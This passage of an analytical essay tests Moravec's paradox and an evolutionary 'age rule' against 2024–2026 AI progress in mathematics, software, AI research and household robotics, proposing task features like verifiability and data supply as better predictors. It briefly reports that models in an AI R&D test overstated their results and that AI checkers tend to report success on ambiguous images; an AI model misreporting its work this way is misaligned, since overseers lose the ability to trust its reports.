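One reply is that labeling a photograph is only a small part of seeing. Mitchell points out that image-labeling programs often rely on accidental patterns in their training pictures and fail on pictures that lack them. *LADDER* (2026), a test of robot arms, found that the models directing them broke an instruction into steps correctly up to 93.1% of the time but tracked the state of the scene correctly at most 70.8% of the time. If machines still can't see as well as people, sight counts as unfinished, like household handling, and the rule gets 14 of the remaining 20 pairs right.

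Another reply is that research mathematics is an unfair comparison, because most adults never prove anything. Programs were proving textbook theorems by 1965, about half a century before they could reliably find a cat in a photograph. If proving textbook theorems counts as human level, mathematics came before sight, as the rule predicts. But mathematics also came before chess and software, which are younger, contrary to the rule, so the total stays at 11.

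Both replies are reasonable, but both redefine sight or mathematics after the results are known. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1988 would not have expected machines to sort photographs before they could write a decent paragraph. Erdil's version does allow for vision, but it bases the timing on the supply of data rather than the age of the eye. He expects early progress wherever training data are plentiful, and the web is full of photographs.

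Robots have also progressed much further on some old abilities than on others. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed what robots could do without human control and found that moving around was far ahead of handling things. Robots already delivered meals and inspected underwater cables for paying customers, while most handling tasks remained in the laboratory. A ten-centimetre error that is acceptable when a robot crosses a room would make it miss a glass. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that could do a backflip still struggled with stairs or a glass of water. Animals have been moving around and seizing food for about equally long, so trait age does not predict these differences.

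### Only half the tasks

Narayanan argued in a January 2026 essay that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox, though researchers and TED speakers repeat it as fact. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the ages and dates. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. If the paradox is right, the points should slope downwards.

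The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. Researchers like tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because human players show that the skill is possible. Companies like tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because they make money. Narayanan says that researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are dull. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script, because there would be nothing to publish. In his view, the paradox really describes what AI researchers find worth working on.

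The small example below shows how strong this effect can be. Its scores are invented and run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how bright a picture is | 1 | 3 |
| Playing tic-tac-toe | 3 | 1 |
| Picking up a sock | 1 | 7 |
| Playing football | 3 | 9 |
| Multiplying long numbers | 7 | 1 |
| Searching a million documents | 9 | 3 |
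| Predicting share prices | 7 | 9 |
| Reading an undeciphered script | 9 | 7 |

Across all eight tasks, the correlation between the two columns is zero, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. If we drop the first two tasks as too dull and the last two as hopeless, the correlation among the remaining four is −0.8, which looks like strong support for Moravec's paradox. Among the four dropped tasks, the correlation is +0.8.

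The same selection could create the age rule. People tend to find old abilities easy, so someone who ignores tasks that are easy for both people and machines will overlook many old abilities that machines have, such as detecting light. Someone who ignores tasks that are hard for both will overlook recent abilities that machines lack.

This shows that selection could have produced the paradox, but it doesn't show that it did. Narayanan doesn't count the tasks in each group, and he couldn't, because he says the dull and the hopeless tasks are both endless. The correlation across "all tasks" is undefined until somebody specifies a list. Some of his examples are also debatable. He counts NP-complete problems as hard for machines because nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. One such problem is finding the shortest route through a set of points, which mathematicians used computers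 to solve in 2006 for 85,900 points on a chip. Machines are much better than people at such problems. One reader, commenting at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, objects that most people take a long time to learn football and find searching the web tedious but easy.

Narayanan also thinks the evolutionary explanation is wrong. He suspects that reasoning can't be separated from the older abilities beneath it, and he doubts Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for machines. That evidence included STRIPS, a planner from around 1970 that worked out how to stack blocks but, like other symbolic programs, was of little use outside closed domains. Later systems such as IBM's Watson excelled in demonstrations but disappointed in practical use. Open-ended problems also require common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox class as easy for people and hard for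 machines, so by their own classification open-ended reasoning is hard for machines too.

He worries that the paradox leads people to expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon, because they think reasoning is easy for machines, and to tell manual workers that they are safe, because they think movement is hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a hard problem, and people stopped mentioning it once it was largely solved. The same could happen to robotics. He advises relying less on prediction, because new technology spreads slowly enough for people to adapt. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. This may be good advice for governments, but it doesn't help us judge whether the age rule is true.

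### A rule for contested tasks

The best reply to Narayanan is that nobody needs a rule for the tasks he says researchers ignore. Another reader of the essay wrote that Moravec never meant to cover every task and was only remarking on the irony that computers play chess but can't fill a dishwasher. A company deciding whether to invest in robots or legal software doesn't need the rule to cover tic-tac-toe. If old abilities are usually harder among the tasks people argue about, the rule is useful even if the pattern disappears in a wider sample.

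This works only if the forecaster can tell in advance which tasks are contested, which is often impossible for tasks that people find hard. In 2024 machines could neither prove the Riemann hypothesis nor reliably predict share prices, and both were hard for people too. Two years later machine reasoning had succeeded at only one of them. Both are recent human activities, so the age rule gave no reason to expect a difference.

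The rule is safer for tasks that people find easy, such as picking up socks. But forecasters can already see that machines have trouble with these tasks. They want to know how long the trouble will last, and they can't learn that from ranking the tasks behind mathematics.

### Erdil's early list

Erdil's December 2024 forecasts gave no dates, so only their order can be tested. He expected machines to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research; software engineering; novels, music and digital art; and much of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it takes dexterity. He thought teachers and pharmacists would be less protected, even though they also work in person.

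AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost anyone expected. In mid-2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. In July 2026 Alpöge and a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, since a machine can find this kind of single counterexample by searching. In August Anthropic described how Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new related result while trying. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which Computational Complexity (2026) called "an incredible accomplishment".

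The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035, and a month earlier Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. His prediction a year before was more accurate. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he said that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures, including a few famous ones. According to one count in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November.

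Mathematicians still have work to do on the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he substituted a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied and that his account of them "might make zero sense". The machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. In a statement reprinted by ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the groups that certified the proof looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas.

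Progress in software has also matched what Erdil expected. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. Claude also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of computer-checkable code in 11 days, largely unsupervised, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Anthropic had expected that to take years.

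In all three projects, somebody had already decided what the product should do. A rewrite can copy the old program's behaviour, and a formal proof of Fermat's theorem can follow a published one. The projects are therefore weak evidence about a large part of a software engineer's job, which is finding out what the customer needs.

Results in AI research have been much poorer. In October 2026 Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. Erdil had grouped AI research with mathematics,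 and his reasons apply to both fields, since the skills are recent and the best researchers are far ahead of the typical one. Yet AI research still needed people for its ideas when mathematics had its greatest result in more than a century, weeks after the test.

His other two early forecasts are harder to score because nobody has agreed what a machine would have to do to count as a novelist or a senior manager.

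### Erdil's late list

No robot in late 2026 could do the whole job of a plumber, a mechanic or a surgeon, so this part of the predicted order has held. But robots have improved faster at handling objects than many roboticists expected.

In February, Rivière and Denain found that warehouse robots were picking and packing varied goods commercially with over 99% reliability. They judged furniture assembly and home cooking to be at the earliest stage of research. The best furniture robot they found could hold one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws. Laundry was further along. One company's robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate. Another company reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

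By July, Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot Memo was folding laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1% success, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The company said Memo wasn't yet reliable at vacuuming, putting away toys, fastening zips or making coffee. In September the robot maker Figure tested its humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the humanoid completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version without prior training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%. As Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, a household robot needs to succeed almost every time.

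*LADDER* shows particularly clearly where robots fail. It varied only the number of objects a simulated robot arm had to move, from one to ten, and kept the scene and the size of the objects nearly the same. The arm ran on a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In one version, the policy received the whole instruction at once. In another, a separate AI model broke the instruction into steps and gave the policy one at a time, checking the result before moving on.

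| Steps | Policy alone | Policy with steps and checks | Policy alone, if errors only accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 58.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 45% |

The last column squares the policy's success rate on a single step (0.854² ≈ 0.73). The policy alone did far worse than that on two steps, so physical mistakes don't explain its failures. It could move a carrot but mostly couldn't follow an instruction to move a carrot and then a spoon. When another model did the planning, the two-step results were close to what accumulated errors would produce (0.802² ≈ 0.64), and the policy's physical mistakes became the main limit.

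This fits Moravec's account well, since planning, a recent skill, worked better than grasping, an old one. But the best system in the comparison had no learned policy. It let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, choose each movement from a predefined set, and it succeeded about 62% of the time, at considerable cost. Brooks and LeCun expected reasoning to be built on the older abilities, but here engineers built the reasoning first and used it to make up for weak physical skills.

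Experts have shortened their forecasts for household robots. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate was five years until robots could run a house by themselves. If he is right, Erdil's order will hold, but housework will follow the Riemann hypothesis by only about four years, even though primates have been gripping things for roughly 60 million years and people have been proving theorems for about 2,500.

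### How much credit the forecasters deserve

Erdil got most of the order right, but this is only weak evidence for his theory. At the end of 2024 language models were already writing useful code and no robot could fix a tap, so anyone who extended the trends would have made the same forecast. He also considered the supply of training data, which led to the same predictions as evolution for software and plumbing. The failure at AI research is more informative, because the evolutionary argument led to a clear prediction there and progress was much slower than in mathematics.

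In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Epoch AI's test supports this claim. He added that much of his writing rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. That idea is now hard to maintain for mathematics. He could answer that mathematics is a closed field like chess, because a computer can check a proof. But mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and nobody had listed the moves that would lead to one. If such a problem counts as closed, much difficult and valuable reasoning takes place in closed fields.

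His warning about false comfort has held up best. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected robots to manage the easiest within a month or two and the hardest within 12 to 18 months. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away but had lowered his estimate to at least six. The demonstrations were unreliable, though, with an average success rate of 52%, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

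### A fair test

Nobody has yet tested the age rule properly, but it would be possible. A test would start with a list of tasks compiled for another purpose. The US government database of job tasks behind Schaal's index would work, and surveys of how people spend their day could add unpaid tasks, such as dressing a toddler. Researchers would draw a few hundred tasks at random and remove those that machines can already do. The sample would then include dull tasks that nobody has bothered to automate and tasks that seem too hard to try, which are the groups Narayanan says researchers leave out.

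Biologists and archaeologists would then date every task before the test began, without knowing how well machines performed it. They would need a written rule for what to date, because arithmetic, driving and laundry are each very young if the rule dates the activity and very old if it dates the oldest ability the activity depends on. The organisers could record both ages but would have to announce in advance which one they would use.

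They would also have to define success in advance. A sensible standard might be to match a typical worker in 95 of 100 attempts, in a place the machine has never been. Sunday Robotics has similarly proposed that companies state exactly what a robot can do, where they tested it and how much human help it needed. Without such a standard, people could argue about whether the 52% average in Holson's challenges counts as a success.

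Effort is the hardest factor to control for. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the gap between AI and robotics to robotics having fewer people and resources. A task may remain unsolved because it is difficult or just because it is unprofitable. The organisers could record how much companies spend on each task and adjust for it, but investors also avoid tasks that look difficult, so the adjustment would remove some of the difficulty the organisers want to measure. Giving several teams the same money and time for every task would be better, but it would be expensive and would have to exclude anything that needs a factory or a hospital.

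The result would be the share of pairs in which machines learned the younger task first, counting unfinished tasks as later than finished ones. Seven abilities are far too few, because the rule would have to get at least 17 of the 21 pairs right to be convincing. A random order would do that well about 3.5% of the time. A few hundred tasks would be enough only if they drew on many different abilities, since a hundred kinds of kitchen work would mostly test manual dexterity. The organisers should also record other features that might explain the order, such as the amount of training data available, because age may only be a proxy for one of them.

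Holson's challenges meet some of these conditions. He published the tasks and his expected dates before he knew the results, and Physical Intelligence spent roughly similar effort on each, with less than nine hours of training data for most. But he picked the tasks himself, and nearly all of them depend on skilled hands, so they can't show whether older abilities take longer. He has since published a harder set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where robots have to help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt. If somebody had chosen an equal number of unsolved desk tasks on the same day and offered the same prizes, the two lists would have made a small but useful test.

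## Which features of a task predict its difficulty for machines better?

If old abilities are hard for machines because of some other feature they usually share, a forecaster would do better to look at that feature directly. Five candidates are whether someone can specify the task exactly, whether a machine can easily check the answers, how much training data exists, how much harm mistakes do, and whether people can adapt the surroundings to the machine. Unlike an ability's evolutionary age, all five can change within a few years, and companies spend a lot of money changing them.

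### Saying exactly what counts as success

Before machine learning, programmers had to write down every rule a program followed, so they could automate only tasks whose rules somebody could state. Arithmetic was one such task, which is why the calculator came early. Training a neural network removes much of this requirement. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that the best predictor of a task's difficulty for machines is now whether somebody can verify the results, because a network can then practise until it gets them right.

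But somebody still has to define a correct result, which is difficult in most jobs. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. When METR reviewed such changes by hand for its *Research Update* (2025), it looked for missing documentation and thin testing as well as code that didn't do its main job. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback.

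A precise goal doesn't make a task easy, however, as the 167-year search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

### Answers that a machine can check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be verified. His examples included a hard sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but a few seconds to check, and a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anybody can propose but which would take years to test.

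The mechanism is reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to Wei, this works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely follows quality. It also helps if the score can rank two imperfect answers.

Narayanan makes a similar suggestion in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. An AI could also write millions of legal arguments, but it would have no immediate and accurate way to learn which ones were good, and this may be what limits legal reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that researchers have not yet established how far recent gains in reasoning extend to law and science.

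A second model can check the answers, but it has to be good at the subject. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had language models answer legal exam questions several times, then compared using the most common answer with using the one a checking model selected. When questions had only a few options, the checking model's selection was barely better, and sometimes worse. The checker helped more on a harder test with many options. All of these questions had a known correct answer, so they were easier to check than an argument in court.

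Wei's law explains why AI in late 2026 was far better at mathematics than at AI research. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas testing a new training method takes an expensive experiment. Trait age could not explain the gap, because both skills are recent.

Measurements across different kinds of work give the law less support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine sets of tasks by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or use a web page. METR says that benchmark tasks, including those in its comparison, are nearly always easy to score, so differences in how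 easily tasks can be checked can't explain most of this gap. In one of the two computer-use tests, misplaced mouse clicks accounted for 75% of failures. In the other, models did badly even though they could read the page as text.

This also means that METR's comparison can't test the law, because it can't show how models do on work that is hard to check. By 2026 the longest software horizons exceeded ten hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test.

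Under Wei's law, AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. The second condition also gives defenders a way to excuse the law's failures. Machines still can't reliably predict tomorrow's share prices, though anyone can check a prediction by waiting a day. A defender can say that the task isn't possible, but nobody can know that beforehand.

People can also make a task easier to check. Once someone has written the tests for a *Leetcode*-style programming exercise, they can be used to mark any number of solutions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker for work done on web pages that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. It almost never accepts a failed attempt, whereas two earlier checkers did so at least 45% and 22% of the time. A forecaster should therefore ask how hard it would be to build a check,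 as well as whether one exists.

### The robot data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the movements of robots on the same scale. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated the difference by converting both kinds of data into time. He worked out how long a person would need to read or view the material used to train a large model, and got about 100,000 years. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that corresponds to:

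- 250 words × 525,600 minutes ≈ 131 million words a year
- 131 million words × 100,000 years ≈ 13 trillion words

Robots need video combined with a record of the commands sent to their motors. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. Most of this data comes from people steering robots by remote control, and he told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of their work yields only eight hours of data. It often yields far less. For a collection called DROID, 50 people took twelve months to produce 350 hours, or seven hours of data per person.

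Goldberg remarks that at the current rate a general-purpose robot will be available in 100,000 years. This figure measures the data gap but is a poor forecast, because if the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. His comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot work, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is over twenty times as much as his largest dataset, but it shows robots doing only one job.

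Simulation could supply data much faster, and for walking it already does. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how the company Skild trained a four-legged robot in a simulator for the equivalent of 1,000 years. The robot could then keep going even when engineers sawed its legs in half. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape where fingers touch things. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

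A robot that tries random movements may also never succeed at a task like hammering in a nail, leaving training no success to reinforce. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering, even with points for intermediate steps such as touching the hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours.

Optimists think enough variety in simulated training can make up for inaccurate physics. A team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot work in 94,200 settings, and the model trained on it could make a real robot put an apple on a plate. The team left out cloth, food and fitting one part into another, which simulators still reproduce badly.

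The robotics newsletter It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* makes the most hopeful calculation. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text behind Meta's model Llama 2, and it assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second:

- 2 trillion tokens ÷ 10 per second ≈ 6,300 years of continuous work
- about ten times as long to allow for idle and wasted time ≈ 70,000 years
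- 70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for videos of people = 0.7 years

The last line is too optimistic. Adding ten years of simulation and ten of video to each year of robot work gives 21 years of data, not 100, so the fleet would need about 3.3 years. That would still be quick for a project that the newsletter expects to cost around a billion dollars. The bigger uncertainty is whether a robot can learn from simulation and video what it would have learned by touching things itself.

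Another plan is to put robots to work and let them collect data on the job. Goldberg and Sergey Levine both favour this. Goldberg points to Ambi and to Waymo's taxis. Levine told Patel that people working alongside a robot can correct it, and that his company's robots had improved just from spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink". The two disagree about how soon the plan will succeed. Levine's median estimate for a robot that can run a house is five years, while Goldberg doesn't expect humanoid butlers or surgeons within ten. Deepak Pathak, who runs Skild, calls the obstacle a chicken-and-egg problem, since a robot can't collect data at work until it is good enough for somebody to employ it.

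In September 2026, a test of a general-purpose model showed that robot data can matter less than this debate assumes. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra choose the movements of simulated robot arms in 42 tasks, without further training for the test. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 specially trained systems on the public ranking. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while the best trained system managed 0.7%. But it succeeded only 4% of the time on tasks that needed precision. It never inserted tubes into a rack, while one trained system did so in 59% of attempts.

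Astra had a written description of each task and the trained systems did not, so the ranking overstates its relative ability. Comparing Astra's own results across tasks is more reliable. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model followed navigation instructions with 92% success but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. This supports the idea that a model can learn about the physical world from text better than it can learn to act there.

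### What a mistake costs

When mistakes have serious consequences, a machine must be more reliable before anyone will use it, and it is harder to let it learn by practicing. Postal companies use Ambi's sorting machines, which drop a package a few times an hour, but no taxi company could operate a car that hit something that often. Levine points out that parents will let a child wash dishes without constant supervision, since the worst likely result is a broken plate, but wouldn't let the child learn to drive that way.

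The last part of the improvement can take the longest. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That meant a hundred times fewer failures, and it proved very hard to predict how long it would take. METR's figures fit this account. The distance Tesla's driving software could cover between failures was doubling about every 20 months, while horizons in software and mathematics doubled every two to six months. However, a single company's cars are weak evidence, and driving differs from mathematics in many other ways.

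Programmers can undo most of an AI agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the files, but physical mistakes are often permanent. Zhang and colleagues used a simulator partly because unsafe movements had damaged their equipment.

Machines aren't always adopted quickly, even when their mistakes do little harm. Lee visited a university in 2020 where delivery robots brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They could do little harm and seemed to work well, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but most places still had no delivery robots. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits explain this better than any missing technology.

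### Changing the room instead of the robot

Robot makers can often arrange surroundings that suit their machines, as roads suit cars. Lee describes a robot bolted to a factory floor that does 90% of a job, while a person sets a box of parts beside it so that it never has to walk. He also suggests that clumsy robots could do useful work if other machines had bigger knobs. The inventors of the dishwasher similarly replaced the movements of washing up with jets of water in a closed box, and left the loading to people.

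Software is the extreme case, because engineers can copy an entire working environment, run thousands of copies at once and reset them in seconds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, lists this among four conditions behind the success of AI agents on computers, all of which robots meet less well. The others are checkable results, plentiful data, and an interface that already consists of text and code.

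Some surroundings are very hard to adapt. Lee mentions crawl spaces, telephone poles and mines, where the work is in a different awkward place each time and usually on somebody else's property. This feature separates plumbing from factory assembly, although both need skilled hands. It is limited as a predictor because engineers can adapt almost anything if they spend enough, and they may change the job in the process. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes but can't do the washing-up in a stranger's kitchen.

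### Does age add anything?

Old skills usually score badly on most of these features, and this, rather than their age, may be why they are hard for machines. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, is about 700 years old. People learn it from teachers who have to put the rules into words, the two sides of the accounts must agree, and businesses have kept huge numbers of ledgers. Carrying a full cup of tea across a room depends on balance and grip, which are tens or hundreds of millions of years old. Hardly anyone has written down how to do it, and nobody has a record of the forces in people's fingers.

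A forecaster who knew only the age of each ability, or only each task's rules, checks and records, would correctly guess that machines would master bookkeeping first. Because age and the other features vary together in this example, it can't show which of them made bookkeeping easier for machines.

Comparing walking with handling objects is more informative because evolutionary age and the availability of training data lead to different predictions. Walking on land is several times older than the gripping hands of primates, which suggests it should be harder to build. But simulators can produce good training data for walking and not for handling, which suggests machines would walk first, as they did.

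Lee gives a possible opposite case, a recent skill that is hard for machines. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks it might take decades to restart the chip factories from the textbooks and equipment left behind, because workers know many settings and fixes that nobody has written down. Ajeya Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could recover it by trial and error. Nobody has tested either claim, but Lee's argument gives a good reason to doubt the age rule's implication that such recent knowledge is easy to automate.

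A skill's evolutionary age may still help predict how much data a machine will need, as opposed to how much exists. If Zador is right that evolution did part of the learning for old skills, a machine needs extra examples to make up for that learning. But engineers can measure this need directly by training a system on increasing amounts of data and tracking how fast it improves. Age is therefore most useful before anyone has trained a system on the task.

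A task's age also doesn't reflect changes in its other features. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free if its cleaners could wear cameras and it could sell the recordings to robotics companies. If the recordings help, cleaning will become easier to automate without any change in its age.

### A month of laundry

Suppose a robot has to do a family's laundry for four weeks in a home it has never been in. It must collect, sort, wash, dry and fold the clothes and put them away, with no human help or repairs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no report of a robot handling any ongoing responsibility like this in an ordinary, unprepared setting without human repairs. The nearest result it lists is an hour-long demonstration in a laundry room by the company Dyna Robotics.

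Under the age rule, laundry would be among the last tasks machines master if we date it by the evolution of hands, but would come much earlier if we date it by the invention of cloth. Neither date helps rank laundry against plumbing or surgery, since all three use the same hands.

Specifying the task is a minor problem for a laundry robot, because most people agree on what clean, folded clothes look like, and the robot can ask about the rest, such as which jumper must stay out of the dryer.

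Checking a robot's work is harder than it seems. Levine says that a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and to a person it is, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says that AI models that do this checking tend to report success when the pictures are ambiguous. Some mistakes also can't be seen until the task is over, such as a wash that shrinks a jumper.

Data on folding laundry are scarce compared with text but plentiful for a household chore, because several companies have recorded folding. Simulators can't yet supply the missing data because cloth is one of the things they reproduce worst.

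Most mistakes would do little harm. If Sunday Robotics' 99.1% success rate at folding applies to each garment and the family washes 200 a month, the robot will get through a month without a bad fold only about one time in six (0.991²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16). But it will average fewer than two bad folds a month, which most families would hardly notice. A hot wash that ruins the wool or a hose that floods the kitchen would matter far more, so the robot has to be much more reliable at avoiding those mistakes than at folding.

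The surroundings are fairly easy to adapt. The family could put out labelled baskets, buy a washing machine that the robot can control electronically and keep delicate clothes away from it.

The five features don't cover the difficulty caused by changes in a robot's hardware. Motors heat up, cameras shift and gripper pads wear down over a month. In a simulated test that changed only the hardware and its setup in such ways, the success rate of eight robot-control models fell from 93.2% to 50.9% at the most severe setting.

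These features suggest that laundry will be one of the first complete household jobs robots can do, well before plumbing, where a mistake can flood a house and every cupboard is different. Robots should be able to fold clothes dependably some time before they can do laundry unattended for a month, and wear and rare accidents are more likely to delay the unattended month than poor dexterity is. We would not expect laundry to come before plumbing, or folding before the unattended month, from the evolutionary age of the abilities involved.

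A published month-long trial that counted every repair and human intervention would do most to change this assessment. If robots needed help every few days even with plenty of folding data, hardware would deserve more weight as an explanation. If folding stopped improving when companies collected ten times as much data, a shortage of data would be the wrong explanation. If a model like Astra learned to handle clothes precisely from very little robot data, the data gap would matter less than Goldberg thinks.

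Researchers could test whether a skill's evolutionary age matters by comparing laundry, which depends on our long-evolved hands, with a more recent skill. The two would need similar training data, ways to check success, consequences of error and freedom to adapt the surroundings. If machines consistently needed far more training for laundry, and for other old skills matched in the same way, age would explain some of the difficulty that the other features don't.
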